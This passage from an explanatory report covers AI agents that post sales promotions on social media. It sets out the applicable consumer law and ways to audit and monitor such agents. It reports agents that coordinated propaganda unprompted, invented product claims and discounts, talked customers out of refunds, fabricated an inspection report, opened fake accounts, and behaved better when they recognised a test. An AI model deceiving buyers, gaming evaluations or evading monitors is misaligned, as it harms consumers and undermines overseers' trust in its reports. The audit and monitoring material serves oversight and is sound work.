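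The motive was therefore commercial, even though many of the accounts may not have had anything to sell yet. An agent trying to reach a follower count can gain followers by posting bland replies to thousands of strangers, without lying about a product. The harm is mostly that everyone else has to scroll past the replies.

X published neither its detection method nor an error rate. If 1% of the removals were mistakes, X wrongly removed 420 accounts. One user reported that X had wrongly flagged an account as spam, then reinstated it about 12 hours after a request for review. X also didn't say how many owners the accounts had, so it is unclear how many belonged to coordinated networks and how many were separate bots.

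Bier also wrote that "99.99% of spam on X is economically-motivated," but he gave no data for the figure, and it is hard to take literally. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* reports that X later identified a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, which it linked to suspected Chinese influence operations. If those accounts made up the remaining 0.01%, X would have about 2 billion spam accounts. Money may still be the main motive for spam on X.

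Removing accounts does not necessarily stop the people who run them. Bier described one spammer who had changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous one. That is a new method every four or five days. X said it now needed 12 to 18 hours to respond. At that speed, the spammer could have been active 10% to 20% of the time, which may be enough to make a profit if new accounts are cheap.

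### Ten promoters in a simulated election

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues at the University of Southern California and other universities tested how agents behave when they share a goal and nobody directs them. They put 50 language-model agents on a simulated social network. Ten were promoters, who had to support a political candidate and spread a campaign hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

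The researchers changed only what the promoters knew. In the first setting, each promoter knew the goal but not who else was working on it. In the second, it also knew its teammates' names. In the third, the promoters reviewed their results every five rounds and each proposed three ideas, from which another agent compiled a shared list of five strategies. Each setting had three runs of 50 rounds. The main averages were:

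| | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters' reshares that went to other promoters | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Promoters' comments that went to other promoters | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Overlap in what promoters reshared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts on the network with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Reshares by ordinary users per promoter post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
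| Comments by ordinary users per promoter post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Knowing their teammates' names made the promoters support each other about as much as regular strategy sessions did. One explained a reshare by noting that the post "has already gained engagement from several teammates." Even promoters who didn't know who their teammates were (first column) chose another promoter for 82% of their reshares, presumably because they recognised the hashtag and the message. Resharing accounts at random would have resulted in 18%, since only nine of the other 49 accounts were promoters.

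The effects on the audience are less certain. In the goal-only setting, the hashtag's share of original posts had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across the three runs, larger than the 12-point gap between the first and last columns. Several other differences were statistically significant, but those tests compared individual posts or pairs of agents. Agents in the same run influence one another, so these tests overstate how certain the results are. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that the team later repeated the simulation with 500 agents and got consistent results.

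The coordination probably carries over to selling, because the promoters needed only to post, comment, reshare and follow, and nothing in their teamwork depended on politics. If the jug seller ran ten agents with a shared sales target, they might well start to praise one another's posts without being told to, which would look to a parent like ten people agreeing.

The audience's response is a much weaker guide to how people would respond to product promotion, partly because the audience was also made up of language models. Users who already agreed with the campaign adopted the hashtag fastest, with over 80% using it after seeing only ten of the promoters' posts, but few people have that kind of loyalty to a water filter. Buying the jug also costs $30, whereas repeating a hashtag is free. Coordination increased reshares but not comments or the variety of the audience, so the promoters may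 have been reaching mostly the same users more often.

Coordination also made the promoters easier to spot. Their posts had a similarity score of about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary users, and their reshares overlapped roughly three times as much. The researchers suggest that platforms should look for accounts that behave alike, since individual posts may look normal. However, these promoters were not instructed to hide, and an owner who has already lost accounts to a ban would probably take more care to disguise the network. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, told Ballon that strict detection could reduce a platform's count of active users, which gives the company a reason to avoid it.

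### Moltbook and the question of authorship

Even when everybody knows an account belongs to an AI, it can be hard to tell whether the agent or its owner is behind a post. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, became famous within days because its agents seemed to be founding a religion and declaring humanity obsolete. Ning Li (2026) argues in *The Moltbook Illusion* that people were behind most of the posts that caused the excitement.

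The forum claimed to have 1.5 million agents, but security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts were operating them, roughly 88 agents each. The site's poor security let a person post as any agent. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most popular screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

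Li tried to separate agents from owners by their timing. Moltbook's agents normally wake up on a schedule, every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. Li measured this with

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An account with gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours between posts scores about 0.2. An account with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores 1.3. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments.

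The method is clever, but its results are easy to overinterpret. Li expected accounts with promotional or task-like wording to post at more irregular times, since both could be signs of human involvement, but found no connection between wording and timing. Li concludes that the two signals reflect different kinds of influence, but it could also be that one of them is a poor measure of human influence. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which the accounts with irregular timing came back first. That fits the theory that irregular timing is a sign of human involvement, but every owner had to log in again manually, so the result may partly reflect which owners were paying the most attention.

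Timing would be an even less reliable sign of whether a person is prompting a sales agent. Software like SlingAgent's times posts to suit the audience, so an autonomous agent could post at irregular times and appear to be prompted by a person. An owner who writes every post by hand and schedules them would look automated.

When a fake account claims that a water jug removes lead, the agent may have found by trial and error that the claim sells, or the owner may have written it. A parent or researcher cannot tell which from the post alone, and an owner who wrote the claim has an incentive to blame the AI.

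## Laws and platform rules for automated promotion

The company selling a product is normally responsible for what its AI agent posts, and blaming the AI for a false post will rarely change that. Most consumer law depends on how an advertisement affects its readers, not on who or what wrote it, and nobody can sue or fine an AI system. It is less clear which posts are illegal and how likely anyone is to enforce the rules. Suppose the jug seller's agent publishes five posts that people in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom can all read.

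### An invented product feature

> This jug removes 99% of lead. Make your baby's bottles safe tonight.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive advertising. The FTC (2016) restated its test for deception in a policy on disguised advertisements. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning it would probably affect what they do. The claim about lead meets both conditions, since a parent has no easy way to check it and would pay more for a jug that protects her baby. The FTC doesn't have to show that the seller meant to deceive anyone. Nor does it have to prove that anyone was injured, according to ANA (2025), an advertisers' trade association.

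According to Manatt's *FTC Issues Final Rule Banning Fake Reviews and Testimonials*, the FTC can seek civil penalties from companies that break one of its existing orders or formal rules, or that continue a practice after the agency has notified them that it is illegal. No such rule covers invented features of water filters, so a first offence might well end in only an order to stop. State authorities and customers can bring their own cases under state law, which could cost the seller more.

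In the EU, the claim breaks the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which bans misleading statements about a product's main characteristics. The directive applies to any trader who targets EU consumers, wherever the trader is based, according to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive. Each country sets its own penalties. When several countries act together, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in those countries, or €2 million if the turnover is unknown, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

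The UK has a similar ban in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose rules on unfair practices took effect in April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

The EU's AI Act also requires labels on some AI-written text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt ordinary advertising copy, but not copy that makes claims about health, consumer safety or sustainability. The post about lead would therefore probably need an AI label, while the honest post about chlorine would not. A company can leave the label off if somebody takes editorial responsibility for the text and a person with relevant knowledge has checked it, including its facts, rather than just clicking "approve". A proper check would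 reveal that nobody has tested the jug for lead. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Article 5(1)(a) of the same Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, according to the law firm Wiggin. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. It could therefore apply to an agent that arrived at the lead claim by trial and error, at least if children drank contaminated water as a result. A wasted $30 would not be significant harm, and Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that using AI to personalise advertising is not manipulative in itself. The maximum fine is €35 million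 or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

### False scarcity

> Only 4 left at $30! The price doubles at midnight.

In fact the seller has 900 jugs in a warehouse and no plans to raise the price. Both statements are deceptive under the FTC's test, because they could easily lead someone to buy today instead of comparing filters first. The FTC's 1983 policy statement lists misleading price claims as an example of deception. The seller would be responsible for the post, and a first offence would again probably bring an order and no civil penalty.

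European law treats a false midnight deadline differently from a false "Only 4 left". The EU directive bans some practices in all circumstances, including falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time in order to force an immediate decision. That covers the midnight deadline. "Only 4 left" is an ordinary misleading claim about availability, so an authority also has to show that it was likely to affect what people bought. The UK has a similar list of banned practices. In November 2025, the CMA opened one of its first cases under its new powers to investigate whether the furniture retailer Wayfair's time-limited sales ended on time.

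An agent can break these rules with a post that was true when it was written. A morning post saying that only four jugs are left becomes false if a delivery arrives at noon, even though the post is still attracting buyers. Claude Opus 4 did worse in the shop contest when it advertised a mystery discount that never existed.

### Praise from an invented customer

> Dana, mum of two: My kids hated water. Two weeks with this jug and now they ask for it!

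The seller faces a larger FTC penalty for the post with an AI-made photograph of Dana smiling in her kitchen than for the lead claim, although the post is less dangerous. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) bans fake reviews and testimonials. Because it is a formal rule, the FTC can seek civil penalties for a first violation. FBT Gibbons' *FTC’s New Rule on Consumer Reviews* explains that the rule covers praise from people who don't exist, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The maximum penalty was $51,744 per violation when the rule took effect in October 2024. Selling invented customers also breaks the rule, so a company like Doublespeed could be liable along with its clients.

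If the seller bought 10,000 bot followers to make Dana look popular, a separate part of the rule would apply. According to NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024), that part covers signs of influence that the buyer knew or should have known were fake.

Real customers can praise the jug, but the FTC's endorsement guides call for them to disclose any payment or free product. The developer who praised the Qwen agent's service on X in return for a free report should have disclosed the exchange. But as Manatt points out, the guides only interpret the general ban on deception, so breaking them does not by itself lead to a fine.

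Dana's photograph raises a further issue in New York, where advertisers have had to disclose conspicuously since 9 June 2026 when an advertisement contains a "synthetic performer". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) defines this as a digital creation meant to look like a human performer but not recognisable as any real person. The law applies even if the advertisement misleads nobody, according to Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026). According to Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026), it also applies to companies based elsewhere whose ads New Yorkers see, but only to visual and audiovisual ads. Dana's post would therefore not need the disclosure without the photograph.

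The penalty in New York is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* notes that the law gives viewers no express right to sue, so the state's attorney general will probably enforce it.

In the EU, Dana's photograph counts as a deep fake, although she resembles no real person. The European Commission's guidelines extend the term to realistic people who could plausibly exist. One of their examples is a video of a synthetic influencer trying out a sponsored product, which needs a full AI label. The company that decides to use the AI must add the label. If it doesn't, it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two, so a jug seller with a turnover of €1 million would pay at most €30,000.

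Labeling the post "AI-generated" doesn't make it legal, because the blacklist in the EU directive bans fake consumer reviews and prohibits traders from posing as consumers. UK law has equivalent bans. A parent who reads the label learns that Dana's face is artificial but may still think that a real mother wrote the words.

TikTok requires creators to label realistic AI-made images, video and audio, and to turn on a disclosure setting when they promote a product. Meta requires a paid partnership label when a business has paid for a creator's post. Labeling Dana's post in both ways would satisfy some of these requirements, but the post would still come from a fake customer.

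### An undisclosed bot

> Ha, no, just me and too much coffee! And yes, it takes out the chlorine taste.

The agent writes this reply when somebody asks whether they are talking to a bot. What it writes about the jug is true. California has had a law against undisclosed sales bots since July 2019, but it might not cover this reply. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* applies only if the person using the bot intends to hide that it is artificial, in order to encourage a purchase by knowingly deceiving somebody about what the bot writes. The seller could argue that the content was accurate and that nobody at the company knew about the reply. A seller who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the section.

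The law also covers only accounts that are almost entirely automated, so an owner who writes a good share of the posts by hand might avoid it. *Disclosure requirements*, an anonymous compliance guide, puts the penalty at up to $2,500 per violation. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), which would amend the law, seems to have stalled. The last action listed in LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB410* is a committee referral in July 2025.

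Elsewhere in the United States, the legal question is whether a bot's lie about being human is material. The loan experiment suggests that it can be, since purchases fell sharply when customers were told they were dealing with a chatbot. The same reasoning could apply in the UK, which does not generally require bots to identify themselves.

EU law is much stricter. Under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, people who interact directly with an AI system must be told that it is one no later than their first interaction, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's guidelines name social media bots as an example of such a system. An agent should disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for, and should always do so when asked. Calling it an "assistant" is too vague, and a notice in the terms and conditions is not enough. A violation does not require proof of intent to deceive, and the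 fines are the same as for an unlabelled deep fake.

This duty falls on the system's provider, who may not be the seller. A seller that builds an agent and runs it under its own name is the provider, but if it subscribes to another company's agent, that company has to build in the disclosure. Article 50(1) is harder to apply to a subscribing seller that removes the disclosure, although the ban on misleading practices would still apply.

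The exemption for human involvement is narrow. It applies if a person properly reviews each reply and sends it as the main participant in the conversation, but not merely because an employee could step in.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. A July amendment to the AI Act postponed some other deadlines but not this one, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Makers of existing systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026). These marks help software recognise AI content, but they don't replace a visible disclosure because readers can't see them.

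### Mass automated replies

> Automated reply from the jug company: our $30 jug takes out the chlorine taste.

The agent leaves this reply under 5,000 strangers' posts about tap water in one day. The reply is true, names the advertiser and discloses the bot, so it satisfies most of the rules above. The EU blacklist bans "persistent and unwanted solicitations" by phone, email or other remote media, but one public reply to each of 5,000 people may not count as persistent towards any of them, and the main US law on spam was written for email.

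Most of the enforcement therefore falls to the platforms. X's automation rules have long prohibited automated replies triggered only by keyword searches, the method the agent used to find its 5,000 posts. In a later announcement reported by Social Media Today, Nikita Bier warned that "if a human is not tapping on the screen", X would probably suspend the account and all associated accounts, even if the owner was only experimenting. He advised people to hold off connecting their bots, or to use X's official API if connecting them was critical. An agent that uses the API can still break the spam rules.

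Reddit and Meta also prohibit spam across their sites, and TikTok prohibits using automation to spread content in bulk. On Reddit, volunteer moderators can add stricter rules, including a ban on promotion in their forum. The usual penalty is a removed post or a suspended account, which deters an established brand much more than someone with a new account.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Public cases against AI-driven promotion seem rare so far. In late 2025 the FTC sent warnings under its fake review rule. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) gives the recipient five business days to describe how it will comply, but does not impose a fine.

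In 2024 the FTC ordered Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, to stop offering a feature that produced detailed reviews from very little input. It cancelled the order in December 2025, concluding that the complaint did not show a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. A business that posts fake reviews remains liable, but companies that make the tools have less reason to worry about the FTC than they did in 2024.

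It is too early to judge enforcement in Europe. The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the new transparency rules only in August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and they do not appear to have publicly fined anyone for an undisclosed sales bot by early December.

Weak enforcement matters because a fine deters only if the chance of paying it, multiplied by its size, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. In the jug example, the false post made eight more same-day sales than the true one, worth $240. If another illegal post gains the same amount, and each post counts as one violation, the chance of a fine has to be at least this high:

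| First offence | Maximum penalty | Chance of a fine needed to cancel a $240 gain |
|---|---|---|
| Invented customer, under the FTC's rule | $51,744 | 0.5% |
| Undisclosed bot, in California | $2,500 | 9.6% |
| Undisclosed synthetic performer, in New York | $1,000 | 24% |

These figures show deterrence at its strongest, since regulators often settle for less than the maximum penalty. An agent might also publish hundreds of such posts before anyone notices. If a first offence brings only an order to stop, even certain detection would not be enough to deter the lead claim.

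### What the rules miss

Some exaggeration is legal. A seller can write "the best water your family will ever taste", because the FTC generally doesn't pursue boasts that few people take literally, and EU law makes a similar allowance. If an owner blocks false statements that anyone can check, the agent may therefore move towards vague ones, such as "peace of mind in every glass". Vague wording still carries some legal risk, because the FTC also counts implied claims. Beside a picture of a baby's bottle, "peace of mind" might imply protection from lead.

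The frightening baby-bottle post is harder to stop. Deception would be difficult to prove without a false statement about the jug. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, but only if they cause or are likely to cause substantial injury, and a parent who buys a working jug out of guilt loses at most $30. The AI Act's threshold of significant harm is a similar obstacle. Manipulation is therefore probably legal in most places if it is truthful and each buyer loses little money.

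Small losses also discourage lawsuits. If 10,000 people each lose $30, the total is $300,000, but none of them has much reason to hire a lawyer. They could join a class action if they realised what had happened, but most of those who bought the jug for its supposed protection from lead will never find out that it didn't work. A regulator can act for all of them, but it has to choose between pursuing this seller and pursuing many larger ones.

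Rules that depend on knowledge may also make it harder to punish an owner who never reads the agent's posts. New York's disclosure duty requires actual knowledge that the advertisement contains a synthetic performer, according to the law firm MSK. The FTC's civil penalties for fake reviews are aimed at "knowing" violators, as Kelley Drye's *FTC Finalizes Rule on “Fake Reviews”* reports, although a company can't necessarily escape them by ignoring obvious warnings. Under the EU's exemption for reviewed text, by contrast, an owner who wants to omit the label has to read the posts carefully.

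### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would turn the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and add new rules for digital marketing. The Commission could then investigate some large cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

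The proposal would require influencers to mark every promotional post with the words "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", and would require the brands that use them to make sure they do. This would help with real people whom a seller pays for praise, but it might not apply to Dana, because the proposal defines influencer marketing as promotion by traders who use their popularity "in exchange for payment", and nobody pays an invented character. The ban on posing as a consumer would still cover her.

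The proposal would do less about the baby-bottle post. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome its recognition that personal circumstances, not only age or disability, can make somebody vulnerable. That could help a frightened new parent. However, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, and the proposal's article on personalised ads leaves it out. The proposal's broad ban on manipulation concerns the design of online interfaces, such as a shop's checkout page, so it may not cover the wording of a post.

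Sibony and colleagues also consider it an open question whether the proposal protects consumers well enough where AI agents are involved. They object that the Commission could add new practices only to the digital parts of the blacklist, and want it to be able to update the whole list. If posting agents discovered a new way to mislead people that was unrelated to interface design, lawmakers might have to amend the regulation to ban the practice outright.

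None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to take positions on the proposal. It would not apply until 12 months after entering into force, so even if both approved it before the end of 2026, sellers would have until about the end of 2027 to comply.

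## How a deployment could be audited

A rule against false posts is hard to enforce if nobody can find out what an agent posted or why. An auditor needs more than the public feed, which doesn't show the agent's drafts, instructions or customers. Nobody seems to have published a full audit of a sales-driven posting agent, but most of the methods already exist.

### Records to keep

The jug seller has to start keeping records before the first post, because nobody can reconstruct a deleted draft. They should include:

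- every draft, post and reply, including drafts that the software rejected
- everything the model read before writing, such as its instructions, its notes and messages from strangers
- the model version, with a copy of the weights if the seller fine-tunes it
- every reading of the metric, with the time
- every account the agent controls.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that companies keep similar material for investigators, including activity logs and information about an agent's tools. It divides the causes of incidents into system-related, contextual and cognitive. If the agent claims that the jug removes lead, it may have learned to make such claims from training on sales figures (system-related), picked up the claim from a rival's replies (contextual), or misread the product file (cognitive). The published post would look the same in all three cases, though each cause needs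 a different remedy.

Rejected drafts help auditors locate the source of a problem. If a problematic claim appears in 1% of drafts but 40% of posts, the fault is in the program that picks the drafts, and retraining the model would not address it.

An auditor also needs to check that the list of accounts is complete, since the owner may leave some out. If sales arrive through tracked links that no listed account has posted, an account is missing from the list. An owner could evade this check by having unlisted accounts tell readers to search for the product by name.

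### Checking posts and measuring drift

A reader checks a post by splitting it into factual claims and comparing each one with the product file. The file supports the claim about chlorine but neither supports nor contradicts the claim about lead, because nobody has tested the jug for lead. A reader who looked only for contradictions would therefore miss the most dangerous claim. A manipulative post, such as the baby-bottle one, may contain no false claims, so the reader should also note appeals to fear, false urgency, attacks on critics and invented customers.

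To find drift, the auditor mixes early posts with late ones, removes the dates and gives them to readers who don't know which are which. It is best to choose the main questions in advance, because an auditor who tests ten unrelated traits at the usual 5% level has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "change" even if nothing has changed.

A real change still doesn't prove that the metric caused it. The season may have changed, or the developer may have updated the model. The agents in AI Village began exaggerating in their emails without any sales feedback, apparently by building on their own earlier claims. The seller therefore needs a control agent that uses the same model and product file and keeps its own notes, but has no sales goal or performance figures. Its drafts don't have to be published. If both agents start to exaggerate, the notes are the likely cause, but if only the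 sales agent does, the likely cause is the metric.

The seller can also use the records to detect drift early. If posts that mention babies sell better than the rest, an agent that copies its successes will probably write more of them, as the Price equation implies. The seller can see the difference in sales before the agent's posts have changed much.

### What happened to the buyers

An audit should report sales alongside refunds, complaints, blocks and repeat purchases, broken down by the post that brought in each buyer. It is safer to count refund requests than refunds paid, because the agents in the vending simulations talked customers out of refunds. A posting agent that did the same would pay fewer refunds without improving its posts.

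A parent who wrongly believes that the jug removes lead, and is happy with it, would not show up in any of these numbers. The simplest way to find such buyers is to ask them, in a short survey, what they think the jug does. If the seller publishes some of the control's posts, an auditor could also compare buyers who came through those posts with buyers who came through the sales agent. Suppose 5% of the first group and 30% of the second believe that the jug removes lead. About 30 answers from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A survey can also reveal false beliefs that come from hints, such as "peace of mind in every glass" beside a picture of a baby's bottle. Its weakness is that the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

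### Why one account is not enough

False posts can be rare enough that a single account takes years to reveal a change. Take a rise from 0.91% to 1.43%, which El and Zou measured in the sales pitches of one model after training. To detect it, an auditor needs roughly this many posts in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

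p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two rates, 0.0091 and 0.0143. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The formula gives about 6,700 posts per group. At ten posts a day each, the sales agent and the control would take nearly two years to produce them running side by side. Comparing one account's early posts with its late ones takes twice as long, because both groups have to come from the same account.

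Bigger changes are much easier to see:

| False posts rise from 0.91% to | Posts needed per group | Time at ten posts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.43% | 6,700 | 22 months |
| 2% | 1,900 | 6 months |
| 5% | 265 | 4 weeks |
| 10% | 95 | 10 days |

An owner who reads the agent's feed could notice within weeks that it has gone badly wrong, but would probably miss a slight change in its behavior.

The formula also assumes that the posts are independent, but they aren't if the agent works from a notebook, because one false note can affect every later post. If the agent writes 100 posts from each notebook, and differences between notebooks account for 5% of the variation between posts, the audit needs almost six times as many posts. An auditor therefore learns more from posts by several copies of the agent, each starting with an empty notebook, than from the same number of posts by one copy.

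Replies are even harder to audit. Williams and Carroll's models manipulated only the 2% of simulated users who were vulnerable to it. If 2% of an agent's replies go to vulnerable people, an auditor has to read about 150 random replies for a 95% chance of seeing one of them. It makes more sense to start by searching for replies to people who mention illness, debt or a new baby.

### Testing the agent offline

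An auditor can avoid the wait by testing the agent without publishing anything. The auditor gives the same 6,700 product descriptions to the sales agent and the control, collects a draft from each agent for every product, and compares the two sets. Software can produce that many drafts quickly. El and Zou's test, with 1,024 pitches per model, had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the rise from 0.91% to 1.43%.

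Many products give a model little reason to invent anything, so the auditor could pick ones that lack evidence buyers would want, such as a filter that nobody has tested for lead or a cream with no clinical trial. If the control then makes false claims in 5% of drafts and the sales agent in 8%, about 1,060 products are enough to detect the difference. Choosing products this way would make the audit a better test of whether the metric has changed the agent, but a worse measure of how often the agent lies in ordinary work.

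Testing thousands of products suits an agency whose model writes for many clients. But an agent that sells only the jug may have learned a trick that works only for the jug, and a test on headphones and creams would miss it. Its owner should ask it for thousands of drafts about the jug, varying the day's news, the sales figures and the readers' questions. The test also has to include the agent's current notes, because without them the auditor would be testing the model as it was before it learned anything. It should also include a few hostile replies from critics and rivals, because the vending agents behaved worse after receiving a misaligned message.

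### When a model does the checking

Reading 13,400 drafts at 30 seconds each would take a person about 112 hours, so most auditors would give the job to another language model, usually called a judge. Judges miss some false posts and flag some honest ones. They are also inconsistent, as GPT-4o's repeated readings of El and Zou's pitches showed.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct the resulting rate with a formula from 1978. People first check a sample of posts that the judge has also read, to find out how often it errs. Then

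true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (specificity + sensitivity − 1)

where sensitivity is the share of false posts that the judge flags and specificity is the share of honest posts that it leaves alone.

Suppose a judge flags 278 of 10,000 posts, or 2.78%. The human sample shows that it catches 80% of false posts and correctly passes 98% of honest ones. The corrected rate is

(0.0278 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.0078 / 0.78 = 0.01

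Only about 1% of the posts are false, so the raw figure is nearly three times too high. About 80 of the flagged posts are false, and the other 198 are honest. This judge overstates the share of false posts when the true share is below about 9% and understates it above that, so it would also understate the size of a large drift.

The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on the sample of posts that people check. If they had checked 500 honest posts and 100 false ones, Lee and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty would give a range from zero to about 2.5%. With 5,000 honest posts, the range would still be about 0.4% to 1.7%, too wide to tell 0.91% from 1.43%. When false posts are this rare, nearly all the uncertainty comes from estimating how often the judge flags honest posts, so most of the human checking should go to those.

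False alarms also make comparisons harder. With this judge, detecting the rise from 0.91% to 1.43% from the raw flags would take about 27,000 posts per group instead of 6,700. A person should read every flagged post and discard the false alarms, which reduces the number needed to about 8,400 per group. This means reading only about 490 posts in total, or roughly four hours' work. Reviewers should also read a random sample of unflagged posts to estimate how many false posts the judge misses.

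Lee and colleagues' correction allows one human sample to be used for several models if the judge errs equally often on all of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this condition can fail. Fiedler had judges mark two models' answers to academic questions and scored the judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which gives a perfect judge 1 and a useless one 0. In mathematics, one judge scored 0.64 on one model's answers and 0.67 on the other's, but in biology it scored 0.18 and 0.53. When the two models shared a human sample in biology, one comparison confidently ranked the worse model higher.

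The same thing could happen to the jug seller. Suppose 1% of the control's posts are false and the judge catches 80% of them, while 1.6% of the sales agent's posts are false but more subtle, and the judge catches 40%. After people remove the false alarms, the audit will show 0.80% for the control and 0.64% for the sales agent, so the sales agent will look more honest. People therefore need to check a separate sample of posts from each. The auditor also shouldn't use a judge that has already helped to select or train the agent's posts, since the agent may have learned what that judge misses.

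Newer methods may produce better judges but won't remove the need for human checks. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes a way to reduce judges' systematic biases but warns that it may not protect groups missing from the human-checked data. A judge that people have checked only on water filters could therefore still be unreliable on supplements.

### Models that recognise a test

An offline test is less useful if the agent can tell it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, replayed the scenario in which Claude Mythos 5 had opened fake accounts. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also more often described the scenario as a test, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026,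 also reported more signs that the model could recognize when it was being evaluated. An agent like the late version of o3, which was honest mainly when it believed honesty would score well, might pass an audit and still misbehave when it posts publicly.

A posting agent is easier to test realistically than most agents because its inputs are all text. The auditor can replay past mornings from the records, with the real product file, sales figures and replies, and nothing in the text has to reveal that the draft won't be published. The auditor can then compare these drafts with what the agent wrote when it was live. If the share of drafts with false claims rises from 1% offline to 5% live, about 280 drafts of each kind should be enough to detect the difference. Random checks on live drafts also help, as long as the agent can't predict which ones will be checked.

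### Monitoring a working business

Andon Labs has monitored similar agents. Its August 2025 safety report covers seven vending machines in real offices, with more than 500 users. Staff read almost all of the messages between agents and customers, but couldn't keep up with the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another, so they used other models to check for obvious problems in real time.

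To save money, these models saw only short, overlapping stretches of text, and they often couldn't tell whether a statement was true, so the company periodically fed the full history to a reasoning model. A monitor that sees only a marketing agent's latest post would have the same weakness. For example, it couldn't tell whether "Still only 4 left!" was true without seeing the stock figures.

Without the agents' written reasoning, it would be hard to tell deliberate falsehoods from honest mistakes. Andon Labs writes that most of the false information its agents gave was unintentional. But when somebody asked an agent running on OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b model for its latest safety inspection report, which didn't exist, the agent considered admitting this, then invented an inspection date, findings and a link, and claimed to have emailed a copy. It had written in its reasoning that it couldn't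 guarantee the link was real, "But it's fine." An agent selling jugs would be in much the same position if somebody asked it for lead test results.

Customers, many of them at AI companies, also tried to trick the agents, usually several times a day. These attempts provide free testing but make the setting less realistic, and Andon Labs was considering quieter locations in case models became aware of their unusual situation. Andon Labs promised in *AI misbehaviour in the wild from Andon Labs Safety Report* (2025) to publish alarming incidents periodically. A list of such incidents can show what to look for, but not how often incidents occur.

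In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the AI evaluation group METR, no agent had effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from its logs, so routine checks could have caught every case. This suggests that ordinary monitoring can catch a lot, but an agent that successfully hid its actions probably wouldn't be on the list.

The Partnership on AI estimates that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and warns that a badly tuned monitoring system may send people too many alerts to handle or miss serious failures. A company that pays $19 a month for a posting agent is unlikely to pay for close supervision unless someone requires it to.

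### Who can see what

The jug seller could do most of this audit alone, but has an obvious interest in the result. Everybody else sees less:

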